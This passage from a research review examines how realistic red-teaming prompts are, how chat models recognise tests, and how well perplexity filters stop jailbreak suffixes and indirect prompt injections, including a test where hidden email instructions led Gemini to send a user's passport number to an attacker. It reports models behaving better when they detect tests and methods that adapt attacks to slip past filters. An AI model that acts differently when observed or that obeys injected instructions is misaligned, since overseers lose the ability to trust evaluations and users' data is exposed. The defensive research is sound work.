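Logs also show how often users send harmful messages and what kinds they send. In WildChat, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages, and 88.51% of those were sexual. Messages it flagged for other reasons, such as hate or violence, made up about 0.7% of all user messages. A search for racist or violent output therefore covers a small part of the toxic messages on this service.

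Toxicity rates differ on other services. With the same classifier, Zhao and colleagues found toxicity in 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. Across all the collections, the rate varies almost fortyfold. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports flagged content in about 5% of conversations and warns that the classifier may miss a good deal.

None of these collections is a neutral sample of users. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. The LMSYS conversations come from a website where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which people put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. The collections also differ in topic, and *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both, shows a cluster of requests for image-generation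 prompts in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. So u(x) varies by service and period.

Toxic messages to chatbots also differ from toxic posts on social media. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) built a test set from real messages to an open-source chatbot and found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets did poorly on it. A search that starts from Reddit threads or relies on such a classifier may therefore find probable continuations of an online argument, which is not what most people type into a chatbot.

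Copied prompts show the clearest mismatch between the prompts a model finds likely and the ones people write. Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat, which try to bypass the model's restrictions, were exact copies of text circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in about 2.6 million turns. The most common appeared 3,903 times, or about once in every 680 turns, and came from only 211 users. The share of replies that were toxic ranged from 16% to 71% across the seven prompts.

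A scoring model can't anticipate which prompts users will copy from one another. Suppose users send a copied prompt once in 680 turns, and it has 300 tokens and an ordinary perplexity of 20. The model then gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰. The prompt might pass a perplexity limit, but the search would have practically no chance of finding that exact text, and its probability wouldn't indicate how popular it is. Social media can make a prompt this common within days, long after the scoring model has finished training.

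### Measuring realism in other ways

People can rate prompts directly, as two of the researchers did in Wichers et al. But raters usually judge whether a text reads well, and a text can read well even if nobody would send it. A gibberish classifier has the same weakness.

A classifier that separates real messages from model-written ones comes closer to what the expected-harm argument needs. Mix equal numbers of real messages and texts drawn from the scoring model, and let D(x) be the probability that x is real. Then

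D(x) = u(x) / [u(x) + p_ref(x)]

and rearranging gives

u(x) / p_ref(x) = D(x) / [1 − D(x)]

The low-perplexity search leaves out this factor. If D(x) is 0.01, users send the prompt only about a hundredth as often as the model's probability implies. A real classifier would estimate D(x) imperfectly, especially for rare prompts, and a search could exploit its errors, but it would at least be estimating the right quantity.

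The most direct way to get prompts that people write is to take them from logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Because users wrote the prompts, no scoring model was needed. But the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so it represents only part of the service.

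Outside researchers don't have such logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a two-year-old public collection. They used each source to predict how often several OpenAI models would misbehave in use. The average prediction was off by a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, so WildChat is a usable substitute for such logs when studying ordinary chat.

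WildChat is a poor guide to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it contains few of them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to these tasks. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which is a very typical prompt but useless as a test.

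### When the model recognises the test

Realistic test prompts have become more urgent because capable models can often distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. This risk is probably small for the base models in the ASTPrompter experiments, but it is significant for the chat models that people use.

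Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and 5.12% when a model had rewritten the last reply. For six groups of traditional tests, the share was 98.9% to 100%. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

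Low perplexity would not remove such clues. One of the six groups was AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems, and GPT-5.2 identified 99.93% of them as tests. These problems are well written and widely available online, so a model may well assign them high probability. They are recognisable because their content and format resemble those of exam questions.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. Better simulation can fix an unrealistic environment, but a task that nobody yet gives to an AI system may still be good evidence to a model that it is being tested. Rewording such a task more naturally would raise the probability that a model assigns to the prompt, but it would not make the task any more common in real use.

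In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measure realism by showing the target model a transcript of a test and a transcript of real use, and asking it to pick the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the test, and 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The tests come from Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the target.

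To improve the tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target model criticise the tester's moves before they were used and choose the most realistic version of each. The share of contests the tests won rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests fooled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 less often, with win rates rising from 2% to 7% and from 1% to 6%. All four models could still usually spot the test.

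Part of the remaining gap may come from subject matter. The 20 real transcripts in this contest came from WildChat, and few ordinary chats resemble a scenario designed to elicit misconduct. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a transcript as a test. It also starts each test from a real session and checks whether the continuation looks less realistic than the session.

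Starting from real data seems to make simulations much more realistic. Williams and colleagues simulated the final stretch of real coding sessions, giving the simulator the original code and records of earlier tool use. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. However, the simulated and real versions shared the same real beginning and differed only in a short ending, which is much easier to simulate convincingly than a whole scenario.

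None of these measures uses the perplexity of the prompt. The closest is a variant of Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, which has the target model assign probabilities to the labels "audit" and "deployment" and keeps the version with the highest probability of "deployment". That is the probability of a label for the text, not the probability of the text itself. This variant performed about as well as the contest between versions.

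As the tests became more realistic by this measure, they strayed further from what the tester meant to examine, a different drawback from the loss of toxicity that Hardy and colleagues found. This was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism kept to the test's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Misbehaviour still rose for three of the four models and fell only for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when a test's harmful purpose was explicit, but it often complied when the same kind of harm was part of routine work.

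Using the extra computing power for longer tests with more attempts produced worse behaviour than using it to make each step more realistic. But the tests that produced the worst behaviour were also much easier to recognise as tests, so a tester who worries that models behave differently when observed has less reason to trust those tests.

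## How much does a perplexity limit hinder a determined attacker?

Attackers want prompts that work, and they have no reason to write probable ones unless the developer blocks improbable ones. A perplexity filter scores each incoming message with a language model and blocks any whose log perplexity exceeds T, a threshold the developer sets. A windowed filter applies T to each short run of tokens separately, so an attacker can't hide a short improbable string in a long ordinary message. But a long message contains many windows, and any of them can set off a false alarm.

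A developer can set the perplexity limit T so that only a small share of a sample of ordinary text exceeds it. Lowering T forces attackers to write more probable text but also blocks more ordinary messages. On a service with a billion ordinary messages a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% blocks a million of them, and a rate of 10% blocks 100 million. A fair test therefore measures how much less often attackers succeed at a false alarm rate that users would tolerate.

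### Filters against gibberish

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against the optimised suffixes of Zou and colleagues. They set T at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore let all those requests through, leaving the model's safety training to handle them, and targeted only the suffixes. Across five chat models, at most 1% of the prompts with a suffix passed the whole-text filter, and none passed the windowed one.

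The threshold was based on harmful requests, so it was not chosen to limit false alarms. On ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter blocked 6% on average. The windowed filter blocked 9%, ranging from about 2% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten ordinary requests. They suggested passing suspicious messages on to other defences instead, or using the filter to help identify malicious users. A false alarm would then require some extra computing rather than cause a refused request.

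Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter by adding perplexity to the attack's objective. With a small weight on perplexity, the attack strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the attack worked less often than the harmful request did on its own. They concluded that the optimiser couldn't achieve both low perplexity and a successful attack. They left open whether filters were a strong defence for language models or the optimisers of 2023 were weak.

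Alon and Kamfonas proposed a similar whole-prompt filter in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). According to Boreiko and colleagues, only Jain and colleagues tested attacks adapted to such a filter, so the early confidence in filters came largely from tests against one optimiser.

### Readable attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of a perplexity filter against a different kind of attack, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the user's own message is harmless, but the model reads an email or a calendar entry in which an attacker has hidden instructions. In the test, the instructions told Gemini to send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved text.

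Shi and colleagues generated the hidden instructions with three search methods. Beam Search adds a string of unreadable tokens to them, while Actor Critic and TAP write ordinary sentences. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks on either model.

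Even detecting unreadable attacks offered little protection on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues tried several sets of instructions from each method and reported the most successful. With the filter on, the best Beam Search attack still extracted the data in 97.8% of test conversations, and the best TAP attack in 99.8%. Attacks can succeed this often despite a high detection rate because the attacker needs only one version that passes. If a filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each version, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 94%.

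Shi and colleagues then ran the searches again with the filter in place. Actor Critic improved from 65.4% to 75.0%, but Beam Search fell to 68.0% and TAP to 62.4%. They suspect a defended model guides a search less well without being much safer. An attacker could still use the instructions found on the undefended model, so these lower figures don't mean the filter worked. The same may be true of the failed attacks Jain and colleagues reported.

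A defence that did not rely on the wording of the attack did far better. Shi and colleagues used a separate model to check whether Gemini's planned action made sense given the user's request, without giving that model the email. No attack succeeded more than 3% of the time, even when they adapted the search to this check. The check depends on the attacker wanting something clearly different from what the user asked for, so it works better against data theft than against requests for harmful text, where the user is the attacker.

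### Detecting where a message changes

A harmful request followed by an optimised suffix may change character partway through, even if its average perplexity is normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for that change with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H_t = −Σ_v p(v | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) × log p(v | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

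Perplexity depends on the probability of the tokens that actually appear, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next. When entropy is high because many continuations are plausible, an attacker has more tokens to choose from while keeping the text plausible.

The detector compares each H_t with the typical entropy of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Subtracting the median of those values and dividing by a measure of their spread gives a standardised value, Z_t. The detector then keeps a running total,

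W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8. Values that alternate between +1 and −1 never take the total above 1, but twenty values of +0.5 in a row take it to 10, although none of them is unusual alone.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open chat models, using 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 ordinary questions. They chose questions whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Whole-text perplexity did no better than chance because of this matching, so the result doesn't show how the filter would do on real traffic. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The new detector scored 0.77 to 0.85, depending on the model, and the best windowed perplexity filter scored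 0.74 to 0.83.

The improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of entropy scored 0.82, while a running total of each token's negative log probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, scored 0.87. So perplexity still contained useful information about these fluent attacks, but the usual filters did not use some of it.

Even with an F1 of 0.82, the detector would also raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 20% of the alarms were false in a test where half the prompts were attacks. These figures imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the ordinary questions. If one message in a thousand contained such an attack, only about one alarm in 250 would be real. The false alarm rate should be lower on everyday messages, since these questions were chosen to be difficult,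 but the detector is still better suited to choosing which messages need a closer look than to blocking them on its own. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide when to call Llama Guard, which reduced the number of calls by 17% to 22%.

The method covers only suffixes added to a request, and a request that an attacker has entirely rewritten may not contain one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recognise the risk of attacks designed to evade this detector, but the main experiments include none.

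### What adapted attacks can do

Defences that stop existing attacks often fail against attacks designed for them. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, showed this with a deliberately trivial definition of harm. An output was unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise, so no failure could be due to a vague rule or a mistaken judge. They trained three chat models to avoid the word, then added defences that process the prompt before the model sees it. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt stopped nearly all existing attacks but failed against one that took the paraphrasing into account. Every other input defence they tried also failed, and the only defence that worked was checking the output for the word.

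Boreiko and colleagues measured how much success attackers lose when they have to pass a perplexity filter. They wanted a limit that would be the same for every target model, so they replaced the scoring model with a table of counts. If C(a) is how often token a occurs in a large body of text, and C(a, b) is how often b comes directly after it, then

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the text doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

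[1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

This is called a bigram model. Boreiko and colleagues built theirs from a trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because many ordinary ones never appear even in that much text. They set the perplexity limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of windows in a separate sample of Dolma pass, as do 99.9% of the prompts in a collection of everyday instructions.

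They then ran five attack methods against ten open chat models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests and giving every model the same safety instructions. Two of the methods, GCG and PRS, change individual tokens without regard to readability. GCG is the optimiser of Zou and colleagues, and PRS is a random search that also surrounds the request with a prepared text. The other three are meant to produce fluent prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate over the ten models with no filter, with the filter and the original attacks, and with the filter and attacks adapted to it.

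| Attack method | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (fluent by design) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (fluent by design) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (fluent by design) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

With the filter on, the mean rate for the original GCG attacks across the ten models is 0.9%. The paper gives 9%, which is the sum of the ten rates.

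The filter stops the original PRS attack completely, but PRS adapted to the filter lost only 7 percentage points of success on average and remained the most successful method on all ten models. Its success rate fell most on Llama2-7b, from 82% to 63%, and by about 15 points on two other Llama models. On the remaining seven models it fell by 5 points or less.

PRS kept most of its success when it had to pass the same perplexity filter as PAIR, so the requirement to write fluent text can't explain the whole gap between unrestricted PRS (89% success) and PAIR (13%). Part of that gap must come from PAIR being a weaker attack. The trade-off that Hardy and colleagues measured on base models calls for the same caution, because one of their attackers was more successful than another and also wrote more probable prompts.

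The comparison can't show how large that part is, because PRS's advantage comes from its prepared text as well as its search. PAIR's prompts are also much more natural than the limit requires, whereas those from PRS go right up to it. Some of the low success rates are uncertain too. PAIR and AutoDAN succeeded no more than 5% of the time on most of the Llama models, and the judge wrongly marked 4% of the harmless replies as successful attacks in a sample of 2,000 replies labelled by people.

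On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, the filter also increased the median amount of computing that PRS needed by half. Boreiko and colleagues then replaced the bigram counts with Llama2-7b's own perplexity, using a threshold that again passed 99.9% of ordinary prompts. PRS needed almost seven times as much computing as it did with no filter, but its success rate was 62% under either filter, compared with 90% without one. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this kind of defence can look stronger than it is, because researchers with a limited budget may give up before they find the attacks that work.

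An attacker needs to find a reusable prompt only once, and people who copy it from a forum don't need to search at all. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out ready-made attacks. They are less concerned about these because they expect developers to fix them in newer models.

### How loose the limit is

A perplexity limit of 38,276 excludes very little. The bigram model uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore passes even text to which the bigram model assigns a lower probability than a uniform guess would.

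A single rare pair of tokens can't trigger the filter either. Suppose six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100. The last pair would need a probability below about 1 in 10²⁰ to push the window over the limit, but counts from a trillion tokens can't produce a probability much lower than 1 in 10¹². The filter can only catch windows in which several pairs are very rare. Unrestricted gibberish contains many such windows, which is why the original PRS attacks all failed.

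A prompt can pass the filter and still be unnatural. The adapted PRS suffixes against Llama2-7b had a median bigram perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit. Their median perplexity under Llama2-7b itself was 56,338, down from 784,487 for the original attack, but the suffix that Boreiko and colleagues print is still a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. A bigram model also scores only pairs of neighbouring tokens. Every such pair in "one of the best way to be a lot more" is common, even though the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

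The small loss of success therefore applies to attacks that avoid the most extreme gibberish. It doesn't show that an attacker could write prompts as natural as ordinary messages with so little loss. A stricter limit reduced the attack's success much more. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold until it passed only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against Llama2-7b.

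A developer would probably find that limit too strict, especially for long messages. A message of 296 tokens, the average in WildChat, contains 37 separate windows of eight tokens. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the filter would block 3.6% of such messages. At 5% per window, it would block 85%. Unusual text tends to cluster, so the real rates should be lower, but false alarms still become more common as messages get longer. The looser limit did very well on everyday instructions, but those averaged only 30 tokens.

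The language of the request makes a bigger difference. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests and ran them through the looser filter without any attack added. The filter blocked 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It blocked none of the Chinese or Korean translations and only 1% of the Russian. No service could use this filter as it stands for German or French speakers, although Boreiko and colleagues describe the rates as relatively low for most of the simpler languages. The near-zero rates for Chinese, Korean and Russian may be no better, because the tokenizer could be breaking those scripts into small, predictable pieces, which would let almost anything pass the filter.

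### When stricter language rules cost more

An earlier experiment on text classifiers seems to contradict the small loss that Boreiko and colleagues found. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier's label changes, for example from negative to positive for a film review. It is supposed to preserve the original's meaning and grammar.

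TextFooler's changes often failed to preserve meaning or grammar. When people rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average was 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original in half of cases. Morris and colleagues therefore kept the same search but required closer synonyms and more similar sentences, in line with human judgement, and used the grammar checker to check each change. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

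"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language", like the study by Boreiko and colleagues, held the search fixed and changed only the constraint. It also found that published comparisons had confused the effects of the search with those of the constraint. TextFooler had reported higher success than an older method, GeneticAttack, but it had also applied looser rules about which words counted as synonyms. Under equal rules, GeneticAttack's search was more successful. Loose constraints had made TextFooler's weaker search look strong. In work on chatbots, weak searches had a different effect, making fluency constraints seem to hinder attackers more than they really did.

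One likely cause of TextFooler's much larger loss is that it faced stricter rules. Morris and colleagues adjusted their rules until people generally accepted the results, while the bigram limit removes only the least probable 0.1% of ordinary text and allows plenty that no reader would accept.

The effect of a perplexity limit also depends on how much freedom the attacker has. TextFooler has to preserve the meaning of someone else's sentence. If ten of its words each have five acceptable synonyms, there are about 60 million versions to try. If stricter rules leave four words with one synonym each, there are only 16, and possibly none of them fools the classifier. An attacker who adds a suffix to a chatbot request has no such meaning to preserve in the suffix. With 100 permitted tokens at each of twenty positions, there are still 10⁴⁰ possible suffixes, so even a strict limit could leave many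 that work.

Among the attacks on chatbots, PAIR's task is the most similar to TextFooler's, because it rewrites the harmful request itself and has to keep its intent. Its 13% success rate is similar to TextFooler's under the stricter rules. But PAIR is designed to write readable text, and without an unreadable version for comparison, its low success rate could be due to the readability constraint, a weak search, or both.

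## Does training on likely failing prompts make a model safer?

Hardy and colleagues claim that the most useful negative examples for safety training will have low perplexity. In support, they cite one paper as showing that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity data, and another as showing that safety work should begin in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. Neither paper compares negative examples of different perplexity.

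### Perplexity and pretraining data

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, looked for a cheap way to choose web text for pretraining. They measured how well 90 existing models predicted text from 9,841 websites, and compared this with the models' benchmark results. A site gets a high score if the models that predict its text better also do better on the benchmark. Let x_k be model k's loss on the site (the average negative log probability per byte of text) and y_k its error on the benchmark. The site's score is

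c = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × [rank(x_k) − rank(x_l)]

summed over all ordered pairs of different models k and l. In an invented example, three models read two sites.

| Model | Benchmark error | Loss on site A | Loss on site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Every model assigns a higher probability to the text on site A. But site B scores 8 and site A scores −4, because the better models have lower loss only on site B. The method would therefore train on site B, which has the higher perplexity.

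Thrush and colleagues found that differences in loss between models help to identify useful text. They didn't find that low-perplexity text makes better training data, and they list perplexity filtering among the standard practices they want to improve on. When they trained models with 160 million parameters on data from seven selection methods, their method had a better average rank over eight benchmarks (1.75) than unselected data (3.75). Those benchmarks tested language prediction, reasoning and science questions, not safety.

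Hardy and colleagues' conclusion wouldn't follow even if low-perplexity text were the best text to learn from. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, so the best text for pretraining need not make the best negative examples, which teach a model what to avoid.

### Safety work during pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, provide evidence that pretraining matters for safety. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data, then gave them similar instruction and refusal training. After this, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can still weaken a model's refusals, and tested them again.

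| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text added, rewritten with explanations and context | 33.6% |
| Dialogues added in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added to harmful passages | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the models slightly less safe, while rewriting it or adding refusals made them safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This supports showing a model examples of harm, but the experiment didn't compare natural text with high-perplexity gibberish, because all the harmful material came from web pages. Most of it was also used as examples of good behaviour to imitate, not as negative examples.

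The same results raise a doubt about Hardy and colleagues' training experiment, which modified GPT-2 after pretraining. Maini and colleagues argue that such late corrections suppress harmful behaviour without removing it. When they used the warning tags only in later fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, nearly four times the rate when they used the tags in pretraining.

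### Training GPT-2 against an attacker's text

For their experiment, which they call preliminary, Hardy and colleagues let a trained attacker and an untuned model continue the same Reddit messages. Each pair of continuations became a training example, with the untuned model's text as the preferred answer and the attacker's text as the rejected one. They then trained GPT-2 on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a close relative of the IPO method they had used to train the attacker. With h again measuring how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred text, DPO minimises

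log[1 + exp(−βh)]

The negative examples were therefore the attacker's prompts, not GPT-2's toxic replies to them. GPT-2 learned not to write such prompts, and the test was whether it would also stop giving toxic replies to them.

This design is the best argument for low-perplexity examples. The value of h depends on how much the odds change, not on how probable the rejected text was initially. Making a text a thousand times less probable improves h equally whether the model would have written it once in a million attempts or once in 10⁴⁰, but only the first change could affect what users see. The formula doesn't show how far the effect spreads to similar texts.

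Hardy and colleagues tested the trained GPT-2, which they call hardened, against an attacker based on TinyLlama. The conversations started from RealToxicityPrompts or from BAD, a set of human-written provocations, although the paper's table doesn't clearly label the second set.

| Source of the openings | Text scored | Mean score before | Mean score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2's replies | 0.082 | 0.046 | −44% |
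| RealToxicityPrompts | Whole conversation | 0.239 | 0.204 | −15% |
| BAD (apparently) | GPT-2's replies | 0.160 | 0.076 | −53% |
| BAD (apparently) | Whole conversation | 0.494 | 0.436 | −12% |

The paper summarises this as "on average 45% lower rates of unsafeness". That figure covers only GPT-2's replies, and the table gives mean scores, not rates. In the four comparisons in the January 2025 version, the toxicity of the whole conversation fell by about 1% to 15%.

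GPT-2's replies to toxic text also became less toxic, so it learned something more general than the exact task it had trained on. The toxicity score for whole conversations fell only slightly, but this doesn't mean the training failed, because the score includes the attacker's text, which GPT-2 can't control. However, a reply that contains no toxic language can still endorse the abuse before it.

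TinyLlama's attacker was also an easy test, since it had been by far the weakest in the transfer tests. The table covers only toxicity, so it can't show whether GPT-2's writing got worse or whether the improvement would last through further training.

The experiment included no high-perplexity negative examples. The attacker's text was often openly toxic, so training against almost any toxic text might have produced the same improvement. The result shows that these prompts can be useful for training, but not that their low perplexity made them useful.

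### Training on varied, readable prompts

Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Gemma-2b-it, a model already trained to refuse. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and told Gemma to refuse each prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each method's prompts and the resulting refusals, so that it would refuse without being told to. They tested every copy against prompts from all six methods.

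The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to a toxic result, averaged over five runs. It leaves out one training set, discussed below, and the attacks that had little or no success against any copy.

| Prompts used for training | Tested on prompts GPT-2 wrote from a few examples | Tested on GFlowNet prompts | Tested on prompts from GFlowNet and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations of known toxic prompts | 18.50% | 11.93% | 92.27% |
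| Prompts GPT-2 wrote from a few examples | 15.18% | 10.82% | 82.50% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 17.21% | 11.09% | 81.09% |
| GFlowNet | 17.68% | 11.13% | 88.07% |
| GFlowNet and second stage | **1.68%** | **0.74%** | **3.75%** |

Before this training, the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 11.57% of the time and the full two-stage method's prompts succeeded 85.16% of the time. Only training on the two-stage prompts made Gemma much safer, including against the other two kinds of prompt. The 3.75% figure is weaker evidence, because the test may have reused prompts from training.

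Lee and colleagues emphasise that their prompts also protected Gemma against attackers trained with other reinforcement learning methods. But the two earlier methods of this kind had a success rate of zero against all six copies, so those results can't show an advantage for Lee and colleagues' prompts. One of the two had already failed completely against the original Gemma. The copy trained on that method's prompts and the original model have the same reported success rates, to two decimal places, against both GFlowNet methods, so either the training made no difference against them or the paper repeats the old figures.

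Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to variety, but the training sets also contained very different numbers of failures. Judging by the original success rates, about 872 of the 1,024 two-stage prompts had produced a toxic response, compared with about 118 of the GFlowNet prompts. Gemma already refused most of the GFlowNet prompts, so it could learn little from training on them. The reinforcement learning set contained even more failures, but they were nearly identical. The results are consistent with the idea that a training set needs many failures that differ from one another.

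The results don't show that low perplexity has a special benefit, because all six sets came from a GPT-2 attacker and none consisted of optimised gibberish. The most useful set came from the method whose second stage relaxed the likelihood requirement, although that stage also changed other things.

The safety training hardly affected ordinary ability. Gemma's scores on six standard benchmarks changed by between −1.11 and +0.53 percentage points. However, these benchmarks don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests, which is a risk here because some prompts from Lee and colleagues' method sound odd rather than dangerous. Maini and colleagues tested for this by giving their models 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics, and found no clear increase in refusals.

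Lee and colleagues also tested the repaired copies with existing attackers instead of training new ones against them. The tests of perplexity filters showed that attacks adapted to a defence can work much better than earlier ones.

### From readable prompts to gibberish, and back

None of these experiments trains one copy of a model on gibberish triggers and another on readable prompts, then tests both copies on both kinds of prompt. Attacks on models that already had safety training give only indirect evidence.

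Developers mostly use readable requests to train chat models to refuse. That training didn't protect LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from Zou and colleagues' suffix, which worked on most new requests. Resistance to optimised attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to likely prompts either. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, one version of Llama 3 8B withstood nearly all direct optimisation but still failed on most requests when the tester could try many likely prompts.

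The effect of innocent rewordings in Angell and colleagues' tests suggests that refusals don't carry over evenly from one readable prompt to another either. A model that has learned to refuse one version of a request may therefore still comply with another that means the same.

Training on readable prompts may transfer better than training on gibberish triggers. A model trained on gibberish could learn to refuse anything that looks like gibberish, which would stop the triggers but do nothing about harmful requests in plain English. A model that learned to recognise harmful requests by their meaning might also resist an adversarial suffix, because the suffix leaves the request unchanged. But LLaMA-2's failure shows that ordinary refusal training doesn't reliably teach a model to do this, and whether training on readable prompts would is unknown.

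### An experiment that would isolate perplexity

A fair test needs two equally large sets of failing prompts that are matched for harm and differ only in perplexity. Without matching, the low-perplexity prompts would probably cause milder or less reliable failures, since the search trades harm against likelihood. They could then look less useful for reasons unrelated to their likelihood.

A tester could start with 1,000 harmful requests and find a probable and an improbable prompt for each, similar in length, that draw equally harmful replies equally often. The tester would then train one copy of the model on the probable prompts and another on the improbable ones, using the same refusals for both, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

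If the improbable prompts are gibberish, however, the sets differ in readability as well as perplexity. A third set could separate these effects by using readable prompts to which the model assigns low probability, such as ones with misspellings or rare names. If this set worked as well as the probable one, readability would be the more likely explanation. A fourth copy of the model, trained on requests it already refuses, would show how much refusal training helps in general.

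The tester should try every copy on new prompts of each kind, on harmless requests that sound harmful, and on attacks developed against that copy. Training each copy further on an unrelated task, as in Maini and colleagues' experiment, would show whether the improvement lasts. The most important test would use real user messages. The copy trained on probable prompts may well do best on other probable prompts, but that would only show that it learned the kind of text it trained on. Hardy and colleagues' claim holds only if this copy gives real users fewer harmful replies than the copy trained on improbable prompts.

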